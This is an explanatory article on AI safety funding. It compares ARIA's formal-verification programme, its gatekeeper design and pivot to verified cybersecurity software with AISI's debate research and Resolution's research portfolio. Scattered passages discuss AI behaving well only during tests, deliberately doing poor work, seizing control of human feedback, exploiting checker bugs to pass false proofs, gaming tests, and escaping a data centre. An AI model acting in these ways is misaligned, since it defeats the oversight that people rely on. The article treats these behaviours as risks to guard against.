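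The engineers could have protected themselves by including their uncertainty in the model. If the model had allowed for any chance of a further fall up to 30%, V would have had to meet the conditions for every value in that range. The function (3/7)^(5−k) does so, but its starting score is 27/343, or 7.9%. The controller would have failed the 0.2% specification, and the operator would have known that it needed more batteries or a better model. Dalrymple and colleagues want verifiers to treat uncertainty this way, so that a less certain model produces a weaker guarantee rather than a false one.

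They also give a formula for mistakes that the model does not allow for. Suppose a controller provably meets its specification for n steps, and the model is wrong at each step with probability at most δ. The controller should then meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ is one in a million per second, this lower bound is 92% for a day but practically zero for a year.

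Partly for this reason, they suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before renewal. Other software would check for signs that the model no longer fits reality and, if it found any, hand over to a simpler backup controller. Switching the system off is not always an option, because a grid, like a moving car, needs something in control at all times. The main dispute about the approach is whether anyone can build good enough models of less orderly systems.

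### The gatekeeper

Power engineers have neither the time nor the mathematical training to build all this by hand for every new AI system, so the programme proposed having frontier AI do most of the work. In the 2024 thesis, a gatekeeper has three AI components: one helps experts write the world model and the specification, another searches for proofs, and the third retrains a powerful model into a controller whose behaviour is easier to verify.

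On the grid, AI assistants would read engineering papers, equipment records and measurements, and propose pieces of a model. Engineers would review each change in a shared system that keeps every earlier version, like those programmers use for code. Other people would decide how much blackout risk was acceptable. An AI would then train a controller and look for a certificate, and a formally verified proof checker would accept or reject the result. The checker would report any fault it found, and the AI would try again. The controller would be used only after it passed.

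An early diagram of this workflow shows some models limited to roughly human level and others allowed to be strongly superhuman. The thesis describes the assistants that work with experts as human-level or nearly so, which suggests that the superhuman models would produce the proofs and controllers. This would keep the most capable systems away from the people they might mislead. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar argument for training a proof-finding AI only on mathematics and computer science. Such an AI would interact with a theorem prover, never act in the outside world, and learn little about people.

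The thesis also gives a sample specification. The probability that someone comes to harm under the AI controller, but would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing, must be below 1 in 10,000. This comparison excludes accidents that would have happened anyway. But a grid fails if nobody controls it, so almost any blackout the AI caused would also have happened had it done nothing. For a grid, the engineers would have to reword the specification to compare the AI with the existing controller.

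### Three technical areas

ARIA's *Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards* divided the work into three technical areas. In the thesis, Dalrymple matched each area to a common reason for thinking the whole idea was impractical.

**Scaffolding** was meant to answer the claim that nobody can formally define real-world safety. Researchers would create a common mathematical language for models, specifications and proofs, then build software that experts could use without knowing advanced mathematics. Models from different fields had to fit together because, for example, a lockdown in an epidemic model changes electricity demand in a grid model. Social scientists would develop ways for the people affected to agree on acceptable risks.

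The **machine learning** work was meant to answer the objection that a provably safe system could not compete economically. The team would have to train a controller for a complex system, at least in simulation. The controller would need a certified limit on risk and would have to outperform controllers without one. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit for this work, but later cancelled it.

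The security rules for this area were unusually strict because a method for making AI systems provably follow any specification would work just as well for a malicious specification. The thesis called for secrecy about the models and most of the algorithms, and for a board whose only job was to ensure that the benefits of any release substantially exceeded the risks. In its call for applicants, ARIA (2025) asked the host organisation to "push the frontier" on governance and security.

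Dalrymple also lowered the technical requirement before the work began. The original aim was a sound upper limit on risk, which is level 9 on the paper's scale. A version of the thesis from August 2024 also accepted level 7, where estimates would become correct only with unlimited computing power, provided the AI actively searched for the worst cases. Three months earlier, Dalrymple and his co-authors had called level 8 necessary for a strong guarantee. The change made success more likely, but some qualifying systems would have lacked the sound upper limit, the feature that most distinguished the programme from testing.

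**Applications** was meant to address the claim that nobody would use such systems even if they worked. Teams would look for uses in energy, clinical trials and telecommunications, and at least one was supposed to lead to a system in everyday use. The preferred problems in the thesis were ones that scientists already understood, that were predictable in principle, and that had an existing solution for comparison. Better control of the problem also had to be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

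Balancing a grid meets all these conditions, which made it a good place to start. But the conditions exclude most of the cases where a world model would be hardest to build, so a successful grid controller would have been only weak evidence that the method could work for AI in general.

### Persuading others to use it

Dalrymple's larger aim was to change how companies and governments used powerful AI. ARIA later said the programme was to build consensus that such AI "should only deploy through verifiable 'gatekeeper' frameworks". AI systems with guarantees would also help defend society against any dangerous systems that others released without guarantees.

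The thesis uses a simple game to explain why one demonstration might matter so much. Two developers each choose between racing ahead with ordinary AI and using superhuman AI only with quantitative guarantees. Caution reduces the risk of a disastrous accident, but for T years it yields only a fraction α₀ of the profit that unrestricted AI would bring. After that, the danger has passed and profits are normal. If γ is the yearly discount factor, the share of the total value that a cautious developer keeps is

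α = γᵀ + α₀(1 − γᵀ).

Dalrymple thought that people in the field expected guaranteed-safe AI to take about 30 years and to offer 3% of the profit in the meantime. At his discount rate of 5.33% a year, a cautious developer would then keep about 23% of the value. At that share, each developer in the game would rather race, whatever the other does. He hoped that a successful programme would change these expectations to 13 years and 6%, which would raise the share to about 54%. The game would then become a stag hunt, in which caution is each developer's best choice as long as the other is cautious too. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the shorter wait, since the share would already be 52% at 13 years and 3%.

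These figures are assumptions, and real competition involves more than two developers. Even in a stag hunt, a developer that expects its rival to race will race as well. Certificates might help with this. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that countries could check each other's proofs without trusting each other, much as inspections have made nuclear treaties possible. Under the thesis, the common language and checking software would be open for the same reason.

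### Why its supporters preferred proof

The main argument for this investment is that tests cover only the situations someone has tried. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. Some hidden triggers for bad behaviour are designed to be practically impossible to find unless the tester already knows them. A system that could tell when it was being tested might also behave well only during tests.

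Testing can also produce numerical estimates. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing help, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers may become more aggressive once they learn that the car always gives way. Dalrymple and colleagues think that powerful AI will itself change the world it operates in, so developers should assume that conditions will differ from those in the tests. A proof also rests on assumptions about conditions, as the solar farms showed, but those assumptions are written down, so engineers can challenge them.

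Guaranteed-safe AI is also attractive because a certificate is valid whatever the AI's motives. AISI's safety case for debate, by contrast, requires evidence that a model is not holding back in training, pretending to be honest or saving its errors for an important moment. For people who doubt that alignment research will succeed in time, this difference may be the strongest reason to fund guaranteed-safe AI.

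Supporters also point to other dangerous industries. According to the 2024 paper, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Regulators can set a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of a given size and make the developer list every assumption behind its claim to meet that limit. The regulator or anyone else can then dispute those assumptions. The introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview with Ammann and her co-author Ben Goldhaber, names this openness to democratic debate as a benefit but notes that the approach is much easier to apply to self-driving cars than to general-purpose models.

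The last argument is that safety could become cheaper with each new system, which would give companies less reason to skip it. Thorough testing has to start again with every new AI model, but once engineers have a good model of the grid, a specification and a checker, they can reuse them to verify each later controller. This works best where the world changes slowly, because engineers must keep updating the grid model as people install batteries and solar panels.

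### The case against relying on overseers

The 2024 paper's objections to human and AI oversight are mostly in its discussion of specifications, which it ranks on a scale. A panel of people who judge a system by their intuitions and preferences is only one level above having no specification. Plain-English rules interpreted by a black-box AI are one level higher. Debate would rank near the bottom of this scale, since a person gives the verdict after two black-box systems have shaped their view of the question.

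One reason for the low ranking is that human judgements do not reveal exactly what people want. Researchers can train a model to infer people's preferences from their choices, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that different preferences can often explain the same choices equally well, even with unlimited data. The resulting model is also hard to interpret. These concerns apply to the original proposal for debate, which trains a model to predict human verdicts.

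Powerful AI makes any such gap more serious. A measure that tracks safety in ordinary conditions can stop doing so once a system optimises hard for it (Goodhart's law). If the measure is human approval, the system's best strategy may be to take control of the feedback. Developers also cannot simply require honesty, the approach AISI's alignment team hoped to take. To prove that an AI never gives advice it believes to be harmful, they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. Dalrymple and colleagues see similar problems with proving that it never lies.

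*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* discusses a passage that goes further, presenting the approach as suited to AI systems that may no longer be safe to interact with directly because they could model and exploit human psychology. If so, letting such a system argue before a human judge would be dangerous. Buhl and colleagues share part of this worry, since they expect training to exploit any bad argument that people consistently fall for. But they want to solve the problem within debate, by improving the rules and the judging, whereas ARIA wanted people to judge the model and the specification instead of the AI's arguments.

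This reduces the need for human judgement, but the engineers still have to decide whether the grid model is right, and AI assistants will have written much of it. Reviewing a model has advantages over judging a debate, because the model stays the same while people study it, many experts can examine it over several months, and one review can serve many controllers. But the model may be too large for the engineers to audit unaided. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could criticise proposed specifications and find cases where two versions disagree, and the thesis describes how AI systems might discuss parts of a model with people or with each other. The engineers would then need a way to tell which AI's criticism to believe, which is the problem debate was designed to solve.

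## Why ARIA turned to verified software

The original plan needed a team to train the gatekeeper's AI components, but ARIA never appointed one. It paid up to five groups to write proposals over three and a half months. ARIA then invited bids for a single £18 million grant, due by 1 October 2025, but stopped the competition without choosing a winner. By May 2026 it had also cancelled the second phase of its applications work, changed the programme's director and published a new thesis. The programme now develops tools for proving software correct and applies them first to defending against hackers.

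### ARIA's reasons

Dalrymple explained the first cancellation in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025). He said every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, showed the same trend. The £18 million would have paid a team to develop skills he now expected "to come online soon by default". He told colleagues he would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive agreed.

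This was a reasonable judgement about value for money. AI companies have their own reasons to make models better at writing proofs, and the models were already fairly good at it. Ammann's later call for proposals cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, in which a model had to write a program for each specification and prove that the program met it. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language whose checker fills in much of the proof automatically, and on 27% of those in Lean, where the model has to write more of the proof itself.

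Besides providing skill, the cancelled team was meant to keep its methods away from people with malicious specifications, under the first thesis's strict security rules. Progress at AI companies does not replace that safeguard. Ammann moved the £18 million to the tooling work, which is open-source or permissively licensed by default, and her thesis does not discuss the earlier concern about malicious specifications.

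The second cancellation affected research on physical systems such as the electricity grid. Nine teams had begun the first phase of this research, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. In early 2026, ARIA cancelled the planned second phase, but it let the nine teams finish their projects and considered extending a few.

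According to Ammann's programme page, ARIA turned to verified software because AI had advanced faster than it projected, "falsifying" its earlier hypothesis that developers might keep "high-risk dual-use AI" (AI that people can use for both good and harm) from the public. ARIA had hoped to show developers a safer way to offer such a system than a public chat service. Nobody outside the developer would converse with the AI. A grid operator, for example, would instead send in a model of the grid and a specification, and get back a controller with a proof that it met the specification.

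This arrangement offers little protection if the public can already chat with an equally capable system, because an attacker will use that one. "Falsifying" is a strong word, since a developer could still withhold a future model. But an attacker needs only one capable model without restrictions, so the arrangement works only if nearly every developer adopts it.

That would take an international agreement, and Ammann writes in her thesis that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". She gives no evidence for this, though it fits the game in the first thesis, where a developer that expects its rival to race will race too. In November, ARIA had said it was still convinced of the programme's vision. By May, Ammann had replaced the goal of agreement on gatekeepers with "societal resilience", the ability of the systems people depend on to withstand powerful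 AI.

Resilience has the practical advantage of not requiring collective agreement. A water company that installs a provably secure firewall is safer even if no other company does. Researchers can also test network software much faster than a new way of running the grid. This mattered to Dalrymple, who had come to expect AI to change society sooner and wanted applications that would produce results early.

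### The second thesis

Ammann replaced Dalrymple as programme director before the new thesis appeared. She had been Safeguarded AI's technical specialist since before the programme began, and Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser. The announcement, still on Ammann's programme page in June, said the existing tooling teams would keep their contracts, funding and objectives. ARIA also had a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had led the DARPA programme that tested verified software on a helicopter. ARIA did not cite her appointment as a reason for the change.

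The tooling work aims to make proofs easy enough to produce that they can keep up with software written by AI. It begins with theory, as researchers look for a mathematical language that can describe a grid's control software, its changing frequency, the chance that a power station fails and the neural network running the batteries, all in one model. Ammann compares this with the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a University of Birmingham project on supermartingale certificates. The danger score for the grid was a simple example of such a certificate, because it never rose on average.

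Other teams are building the infrastructure, since today's proof software was designed for people, not for large numbers of AI agents. Ammann wants a shared database that accepts a new theorem only if it comes with a valid proof. It would check each addition without rechecking everything else. Each agent would work on its own copy, and the database would record failed attempts as well as successful ones.

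Once machines write and check the proofs, people's main task is to make sure the specification and assumptions are right. The third part of the work therefore covers how people and AI systems work together. Its tools would show reviewers unusual cases and hidden assumptions, and let them trace where each decision came from. Scalable oversight, as Ammann uses the term, also belongs to this part. Debate could be one way to provide that oversight, but she does not mention debate.

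The last part, which ARIA calls sociotechnical integration, covers decisions that mathematics cannot settle, such as how much risk the people affected will accept. It also covers how one organisation can rely on another's proof. If a supplier gives a regulator a proof about its grid software, the regulator needs to know that the proof applies to the version actually running, but the supplier may not want to reveal the code. Cryptographic methods might let the regulator check the proof without seeing the code.

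By May 2026 ARIA had allocated all the money for tooling but still had some for applications. Ammann plans to start with cybersecurity and move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. The programme ends in late 2027, so any work on those harder systems would have to start soon. She has left open whether to hold another call for applications in 2027, and expects the most important uses to come from other people after the programme ends.

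### What a verified firewall would prove

In November 2025, Dalrymple's "leading hypothesis" for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send commands over dedicated wires, but many of these connections now run over the internet. A firewall controls which messages get through, and a proof would cover every possible message.

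Ammann's thesis does not mention the firewall, but the first example in Ammann's call for proposals is closely related. It concerns private networks that use WireGuard, a system for encrypted connections. A central program specifies which other devices each device may contact, and the task is to prove that this program never lets in a device the operator has not authorised.

In simplified form, let A be the set of connections that the operator currently allows, and C the set that the devices are configured to accept. The specification is that, at all times,

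C ⊆ A.

In words, the devices never accept a connection that the operator does not allow. Engineers can prove this in two steps:

1. The statement is true when the network starts, because no device accepts any connections yet and C is empty.
2. If the statement is true before the program does something, such as adding a device, changing a key or withdrawing permission, it is still true afterwards.

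The statement must then be true after any sequence of actions, however long, including sequences that nobody has tested.

Suppose an engineer leaves the grid company. The program removes the engineer's laptop from A immediately but does not update the substation until an hour later. During that hour, C contains a connection that is not in A. A tester could easily miss this by not trying to connect in that time, but the checker will not accept a proof of the second step, because the step is false for this program. The programmers could fix the problem by updating the substation first. But the substation might be offline, so they might also need every permission to expire automatically unless the program renews it.

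The proof would not stop a thief from using a stolen authorised laptop before anyone reported it missing. It would also depend on WireGuard's encryption working and on the company having given each device the right identity.

### Why start with cybersecurity

Hackers usually have an advantage because they need to find only one way in, while defenders have to protect all of them. In the call, Ammann argues that this advantage comes from how people build software and is not inevitable. An attack over a network works by making a program do something its designers did not intend. If a proof rules out all such behaviour, even an attacker with a superhuman AI has nothing to find. If AI does the work that proofs require, AI progress will make defence easier as well as attack.

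The argument applies only to what the call describes as "pure cyber", which excludes deceiving staff, tampering with suppliers' software and setting up a secure system incorrectly. The call estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, and that solving it would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year. That figure is for a complete solution, so it is a poor guide to what a few projects can achieve. Attackers would also adapt. An AI that could not get past the grid's firewall might phone an employee and talk them into giving it a password.

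ARIA set aside £20 million for the call, whose first round closed on 1 July 2026. It planned to give three to six "blue teams" roughly £2.5–3.5 million each to build and verify software, and a separate "red team" £2–3 million to attack the results. The work runs in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building a component and proving it secure, while the red team watches. The red team then has a week to break in, and in the last week the blue team studies the red team's report and chooses a harder target.

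The attacks are necessary because the specification might be incomplete, or the real system might not match the proof's assumptions. ARIA will therefore judge each component on both its proof and how well it resists attack, much as a safety case combines different kinds of evidence.

By October ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects. Ammann's programme page lists subjects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices, but does not name the teams. In early December, according to Ammann's funding page, ARIA still planned to announce the successful applicants "in the coming months". Seven blue teams and one red team would cost at least £19.5 million under the original plan, and ARIA was still inviting applications. Some of the awards are therefore probably smaller than planned, unless the budget has grown.

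### Which dangers each plan addresses

The first thesis was a plan to control what powerful AI systems could do. The second is a plan to use AI to strengthen the things such systems might attack, on the assumption that many of them will operate without a gatekeeper. The two plans and debate would protect the electricity grid against different dangers.

| Danger | Gatekeeper (2024 thesis) | Verified software (2026 thesis) | Debate |
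|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's AI writes a controller that causes a blackout | A certificate limits the probability, if the grid model is right | Little protection until the programme returns to physical systems | Poorly suited, because one mistake could be disastrous |
| Criminals use another AI to attack the control network | Works only if that AI also has a gatekeeper | Blocks the kinds of attack that the proof covers | No direct protection |
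| An AI adviser hides the risk of holding less power in reserve | The operator relies only on results that the AI can certify | No protection | The main purpose of the method |
| An AI agent tries to escape from its data centre | The gatekeeper blocks the action | Verified barriers could contain it | Training could make an attempt less likely |

The gatekeeper was partly an alternative to debate, because an operator who accepted only certified results would have less need for an honest AI adviser. Verified software does not replace such an adviser, since a secure network does not stop people from following bad advice. If people are going to use general-purpose AI systems anyway, someone has to make those systems honest, which is what debate is meant to do.

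ARIA's change of plan therefore makes alignment research more important. It also makes Safeguarded AI less attractive to people who expect that research to fail. The new programme would protect against some attacks by a hostile AI, but not against the AI's influence over the people who use it.

The new programme could, however, help debate directly. Buhl and colleagues' safety case relies on an offline data centre to limit the damage an AI research agent can do. A proof that the software isolating the agent works as intended would strengthen that part of the case. ARIA's project on containing AI agents might eventually provide one, although the proof would not cover an agent that persuaded staff to carry something out of the building.

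Proof checkers could also improve how companies train models. A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to write code that passes those tests and fails elsewhere. Dalrymple pointed out that a checker that requires a proof for every case is much harder to cheat, and he hoped AI companies would train their models with ARIA's tools. Debate also provides training rewards, but for questions whose answers nobody can formally check. A company could use proofs for the grid's software and debates for its winter report.

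Ammann seems to see the approaches as complementary. While she was technical specialist, she discussed scalable oversight alongside formal guarantees and secure code in *How to Avoid Two AI Catastrophes*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview.

### How much the plan depends on aligned AI

Ammann's call for proposals states that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". This is true of the proofs themselves, but the AI could still do poor work on purpose, or draft a specification for the private network that leaves out what happens when someone loses permission. It could also look for a bug in the checker that would let it pass off a false proof as valid. To guard against this last danger, the call invites projects that verify the proof checkers themselves.

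Ammann's thesis leaves open whether to assume that frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". If they do not, the first effect would be slower work, because people would have to write more of the specifications themselves and examine the AI's suggestions more carefully. Software that engineers had already verified against a sound specification would stay as secure as before.

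## The case for funding several approaches at once

A funder might find neither case strong enough. Nobody can yet prove that debate would work on a system much more capable than its judges, and ARIA has replaced its plan for gatekeepers with a narrower one. The founders of Resolution, Irving's new non-profit, know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed by itself, so they want to pursue many at once in the hope that a few will work.

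The founders include the group from AISI and researchers from Timaeus, which studies alignment using singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn. The founders first called the organisation Sequent, which is also the name of an unrelated London start-up that verifies code.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that he left the institute for family reasons. Returning to the United States suited his partner, and he can do his work only in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. His move is therefore not evidence that the institute had dropped debate. He hasn't dropped it either, since he still includes scalable oversight, which includes debate, in the combination of methods he thinks most likely to succeed.

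### What Resolution's portfolio contains

Debate belongs to the scalable oversight part of the portfolio, along with the complexity theory that describes what a weak judge can supervise. Learning theorists will study what training does to a network and at what stage. Other projects study personas, the clusters of related traits that a model picks up from human writing. In an experiment Irving cites, researchers trained a model to write insecure code without saying so, and the model began to express admiration for dictators. The portfolio also includes philosophy and agent foundations, which uses mathematics to study idealised reasoners, including ones that reason about themselves.

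Each area is to have a research director who chooses its direction and staff and reports to Irving. A project can succeed by finding an obstacle. If theorists proved that a widely used training method must fail beyond a certain level of ability, companies could change the method, or governments would have a stronger reason to slow development. The founders did not join an AI company partly because they thought it would be harder to publicise bad news like this there. They also believe that safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few ideas, most of them purely experimental.

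ARIA's kind of formal verification is not on Resolution's list, although the founders invite suggestions for new areas. The argument for a portfolio still supports funding it, because it would fail for different reasons than debate would. A verified firewall would still work even if debaters could win with obfuscated arguments, and debate does not depend on the world models that engineers may be unable to build well enough for verification.

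Suppose that six approaches each have a 10% chance of success. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%.

Now suppose that all six need the same thing, such as enough time before superintelligence arrives, and that there is an even chance of getting it. Each approach has a 20% chance if there is enough time and none otherwise, so its overall chance is still 10%. But the probability that at least one succeeds falls to

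0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁶) ≈ 37%,

and no number of extra approaches could raise it above 50%. Resolution's projects do share some requirements. They all rely on AI systems to speed up the research, and Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years. They also have the same funder and the same chief scientist. A funder who wanted independent chances would need to support some work elsewhere.

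### Safe equilibria that training cannot reach

Resolution also argues that unfinished results from different fields can complete each other. Its main example is the worry that training might never reach debate's honest equilibrium. Debate theorists try to show that this equilibrium exists, while learning theorists study what behaviour training actually produces.

A toy game shows how an equilibrium can be safe but unreachable. Let x be how far the proposer overstates its case for holding less power in reserve on the electricity grid, with negative values for understating it. Let y be how trusting the critic is, with negative values for being too suspicious. The proposer scores xy and the critic scores −xy, so the proposer gains by overstating its case to a trusting critic and by understating it to a suspicious one. The only equilibrium is x = 0 and y = 0, where the proposer is honest and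 the critic is neither trusting nor suspicious.

Suppose that both learn by taking small steps in whichever direction would currently improve their score. If η is the size of the step, their new positions are

x′ = x + ηy and y′ = y − ηx.

Squaring these and adding them gives

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

The left-hand side is the new squared distance from the honest equilibrium, so every step moves the players further away. With η = 0.1, they are 64% further away after 100 steps. The proposer overstates, the critic becomes suspicious, the proposer switches to understating, the critic relaxes, and the cycle repeats with larger swings.

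A known remedy for this game is for each player to also allow for how its opponent has just changed. If the steps are small, the two then spiral inwards to the honest equilibrium. This changes only the method of learning, not the rules or the scores. Debate between language models is far more complicated, but Resolution suggests that learning theory might help in a similar way, by showing which equilibria a given training method will find.

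Debate might help learning theory in return. The founders expect Timaeus's work to identify when in training a model is easiest to influence, but not what to teach it then. Scalable oversight methods such as debate could fill that gap. Research on personas might then mean that neither learning theory nor oversight has to be as accurate. Irving hopes that good behaviour has a "basin of attraction", a range of starting points from which further training draws a model towards behaving well. If so, oversight would only have to get the model into that range. He does not expect anyone to achieve alignment in time if it requires hitting a precise target.

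These were hopes at the launch rather than results, but they explain why the founders wanted one organisation instead of a network of small ones. If superintelligence is three years away, separate groups that exchange ideas every six months will do so only six times before it arrives, while people in the same building can do so every week. A large organisation can also spread the cost of strong security over many projects, and AI companies may demand such security before they share their most advanced models.

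### Why not back the favourite?

80,000 Hours asked Irving whether Resolution would put everything into its best idea if time became very short. He said it would not, mainly because the more computing a project already has, the less it gains from adding more. Only someone very confident in one approach should give the others nothing.

For example, suppose that a funder has £100 million and considers debate twice as promising as formal verification. Suppose also that the value of research grows with the square root of the money spent on it, so that four times the money produces twice the value. If d and v are the amounts in millions, the total value is

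2√d + √v.

Giving all £100 million to debate produces a value of 20. Giving £80 million to debate and £20 million to verification produces 22.4, which is 12% more. Even if debate were three times as promising as verification, the best division would still give verification £10 million.

The square root is only an assumption, and it favours small grants because it makes the first pound the most productive. Some research produces nothing until it reaches a certain size. A few theorists with a good idea may be enough to make progress on debate, and Irving thinks that small groups can be powerful. A shared language for proofs, with a database and tools that other engineers can use, probably needs much more money before it is useful. A funder might do better to pay for all of one such project than for parts of five.

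Irving gave two other reasons. He expects people to be arguing about how close superintelligence is until perhaps a week before someone builds it, so there may never be an agreed moment to concentrate on one approach. He also wants researchers to know that Resolution will not suddenly abandon their work, since people who fear for their jobs are unlikely to help automate them.

Because returns diminish, funders also need to know what others are funding. Resolution emphasises theory because, according to Irving, AI companies do hardly any. ARIA cancelled its £18 million machine learning grant for a similar reason. Irving also thinks that many safety researchers at AI companies would do more good in a government or a non-profit, where fewer people do such work.

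### The budgets compared

| Programme | Sum | Dates | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | £59m | Launched in 2024, due to end in late 2027 | Outside teams working on the theory and tools of formal verification, and since 2026 on verified software for cybersecurity |
| The Alignment Project (AISI and partners) | £27m | Launched in July 2025 with over £15m; first 60 grants in February 2026 | Outside researchers from many fields, with grants of £50,000 to £1m |
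| Resolution (Coefficient Giving) | $160m, of which $108m is firm and $52m conditional | Launched in June 2026, with the grant following later | Its own staff and computing, and a small budget for grants to others |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large American philanthropic funder. Resolution will receive $52 million of the grant only if it hires successfully and needs the computing power. At $1.30 to the pound, the whole grant is worth about £123 million and the unconditional part about £83 million, both more than the budget of ARIA's programme.

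The three sums do not show that debate now has more money than formal verification. None of them is a budget for debate. Resolution will divide its grant among all its research areas and has not published the shares. The Alignment Project's total leaves out the salaries of the institute's own alignment team, whereas Resolution's grant covers its staff. ARIA's £59 million covers more than three years and includes work done under a plan that ARIA has since changed. ARIA also funds the Alignment Project, so if its contribution came from the Safeguarded AI budget, the table counts that money twice.

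The two grants also pay for different things. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research centre, announced an Alignment Project grant that supports five full-time researchers for two years. The fund's usual maximum is £1 million, which would be £100,000 per researcher per year. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff two years after its launch. Even with 80, its firm funding would be $1.35 million per person, although it has not said how many years the money must last. It promises salaries well above those in universities and non-profits, but a large part of the grant will presumably pay for computing.

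Staff numbers are also hard to compare. UK AISI had over 100 technical staff in August 2026, most of whom work on subjects other than alignment. ARIA pays outside teams, and Ammann's programme page lists 22 projects on the theory of its tools alone. Two of them, on learning-theoretic AI safety and computational mechanics, are close to subjects in Resolution's portfolio. ARIA's programme therefore includes some of the variety that Resolution recommends, though the table lists its budget as money for formal verification.

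The growth in private funding is easier to see. When the Alignment Project began in 2025, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared it with the roughly $12 million Open Philanthropy had given the field the previous year. The same funder's grant to Resolution is 13 times that $12 million. Resolution says the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

### What the Alignment Project is paying for

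Unlike Resolution, the Alignment Project gives separate grants to people who mostly work in other fields. Applications were open from 30 July to 10 September 2025 (UK AISI, *How to apply*). More than 800 arrived, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The team shortlisted 101 proposals, helped the applicants improve them, and chose 60 (UK AISI, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). The successful projects were in eight countries (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*).

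UK AISI and the grant-holders' institutions have publicised at least 11 projects. Four of these are Canadian and may not be among the 60. Of the 11, one is about scalable oversight and none is about formal verification.

The scalable oversight project is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. This resembles debate, but debate trains the critic to win, while LawZero trains its checker to have as little agency as possible, so that it has no aims of its own to hide.

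Three of the other projects use economics or game theory. Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at MIT and their colleagues are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should be made to forget. TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) announces a project on how to design interactions between people and AI. Zhijing Jin, in Canada, is looking for provable guarantees about groups of AI agents. Jin's project is the closest of the 11 to ARIA's work, but its guarantees come from game theory rather than machine-checked proofs about software.

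Another three projects study how training shapes AI models. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method meant to make it easier to predict which solution a network will reach. Their colleague Ben Van Roy is building a mathematical model of how training could produce a catastrophically misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. The Canadian physicist Yonatan Kahn is using simulated data from high-energy physics, where researchers know the true answer, to study how AI systems learn.

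The remaining four deal with problems that a safety case based on debate would also have to solve, although none of the announcements mentions debate:

- A Stanford team led by John Duchi is studying what data an AI system needs in order to reflect people's honest preferences. Debate relies on human judgements as its source of reward.
- The ELLIS researchers are investigating whether models can tell when someone is testing them. A model that can might be honest only during training.
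- Linglong Kong is trying to establish when further training can be trusted to correct a model already in use. Buhl and colleagues' safety case relies on such training.
- Bei Jiang is estimating failure rates too low for ordinary tests to detect. Someone who relied on debate would need to know how often the system still made mistakes.

*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) lists the last two among four Canadian projects. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, is giving each project $165,000 for a year, with a possible second year.

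These 11 are only the projects that someone chose to publicise, so the proportions may differ among the rest. UK AISI explained that the fund's many questions about debate reflected what its own teams had worked on, not a judgement of importance. The known grants fit that explanation, since they cover a much wider range of work.

In February 2026, UK AISI still expected to open a second round that summer. It has not linked its later change of plan to the departures for Resolution.

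### Where other organisations stand

Few of the organisations involved support only one approach. Bengio co-wrote the 2024 paper on guaranteed-safe AI, advises the Alignment Project and leads a non-profit that it funds. Resolution lists his Scientist AI as a form of scalable oversight. The Alignment Project's other backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Its reason, as reported in Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, is that independent teams should test different assumptions and approaches.

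Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind, guesses that its plan for superintelligence, like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, combines some form of scalable oversight, close monitoring, and training that gives the model a good character. Debate is only one form of scalable oversight, so even if he is right, Google DeepMind might be relying on another form.

Formal methods have a longer history of support from outside AI safety than debate has. DARPA has funded them, and AI companies have their own interest in models that write proofs, so verification may need less help from people worried about AI. But teaching a model to prove theorems doesn't produce a world model of the electricity grid or settle how much risk of a blackout is acceptable. ARIA's original programme was meant to pay for that work, which is the part most likely to go unfunded.

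### The shortage of senior researchers

An obvious objection to a portfolio is that experienced people are harder to divide than money. If only a few dozen researchers can lead a project in alignment theory, six new research areas may each get a leader but too few colleagues, and other organisations may lose people they depend on. Resolution's founders accept much of this. They describe the shortage of people who can found new teams as one of the main limits on spending money well, and admit that they may make it worse by recruiting the same people as everyone else. They do not plan to hire researchers who need substantial mentoring, so they may also reduce opportunities for future leaders.

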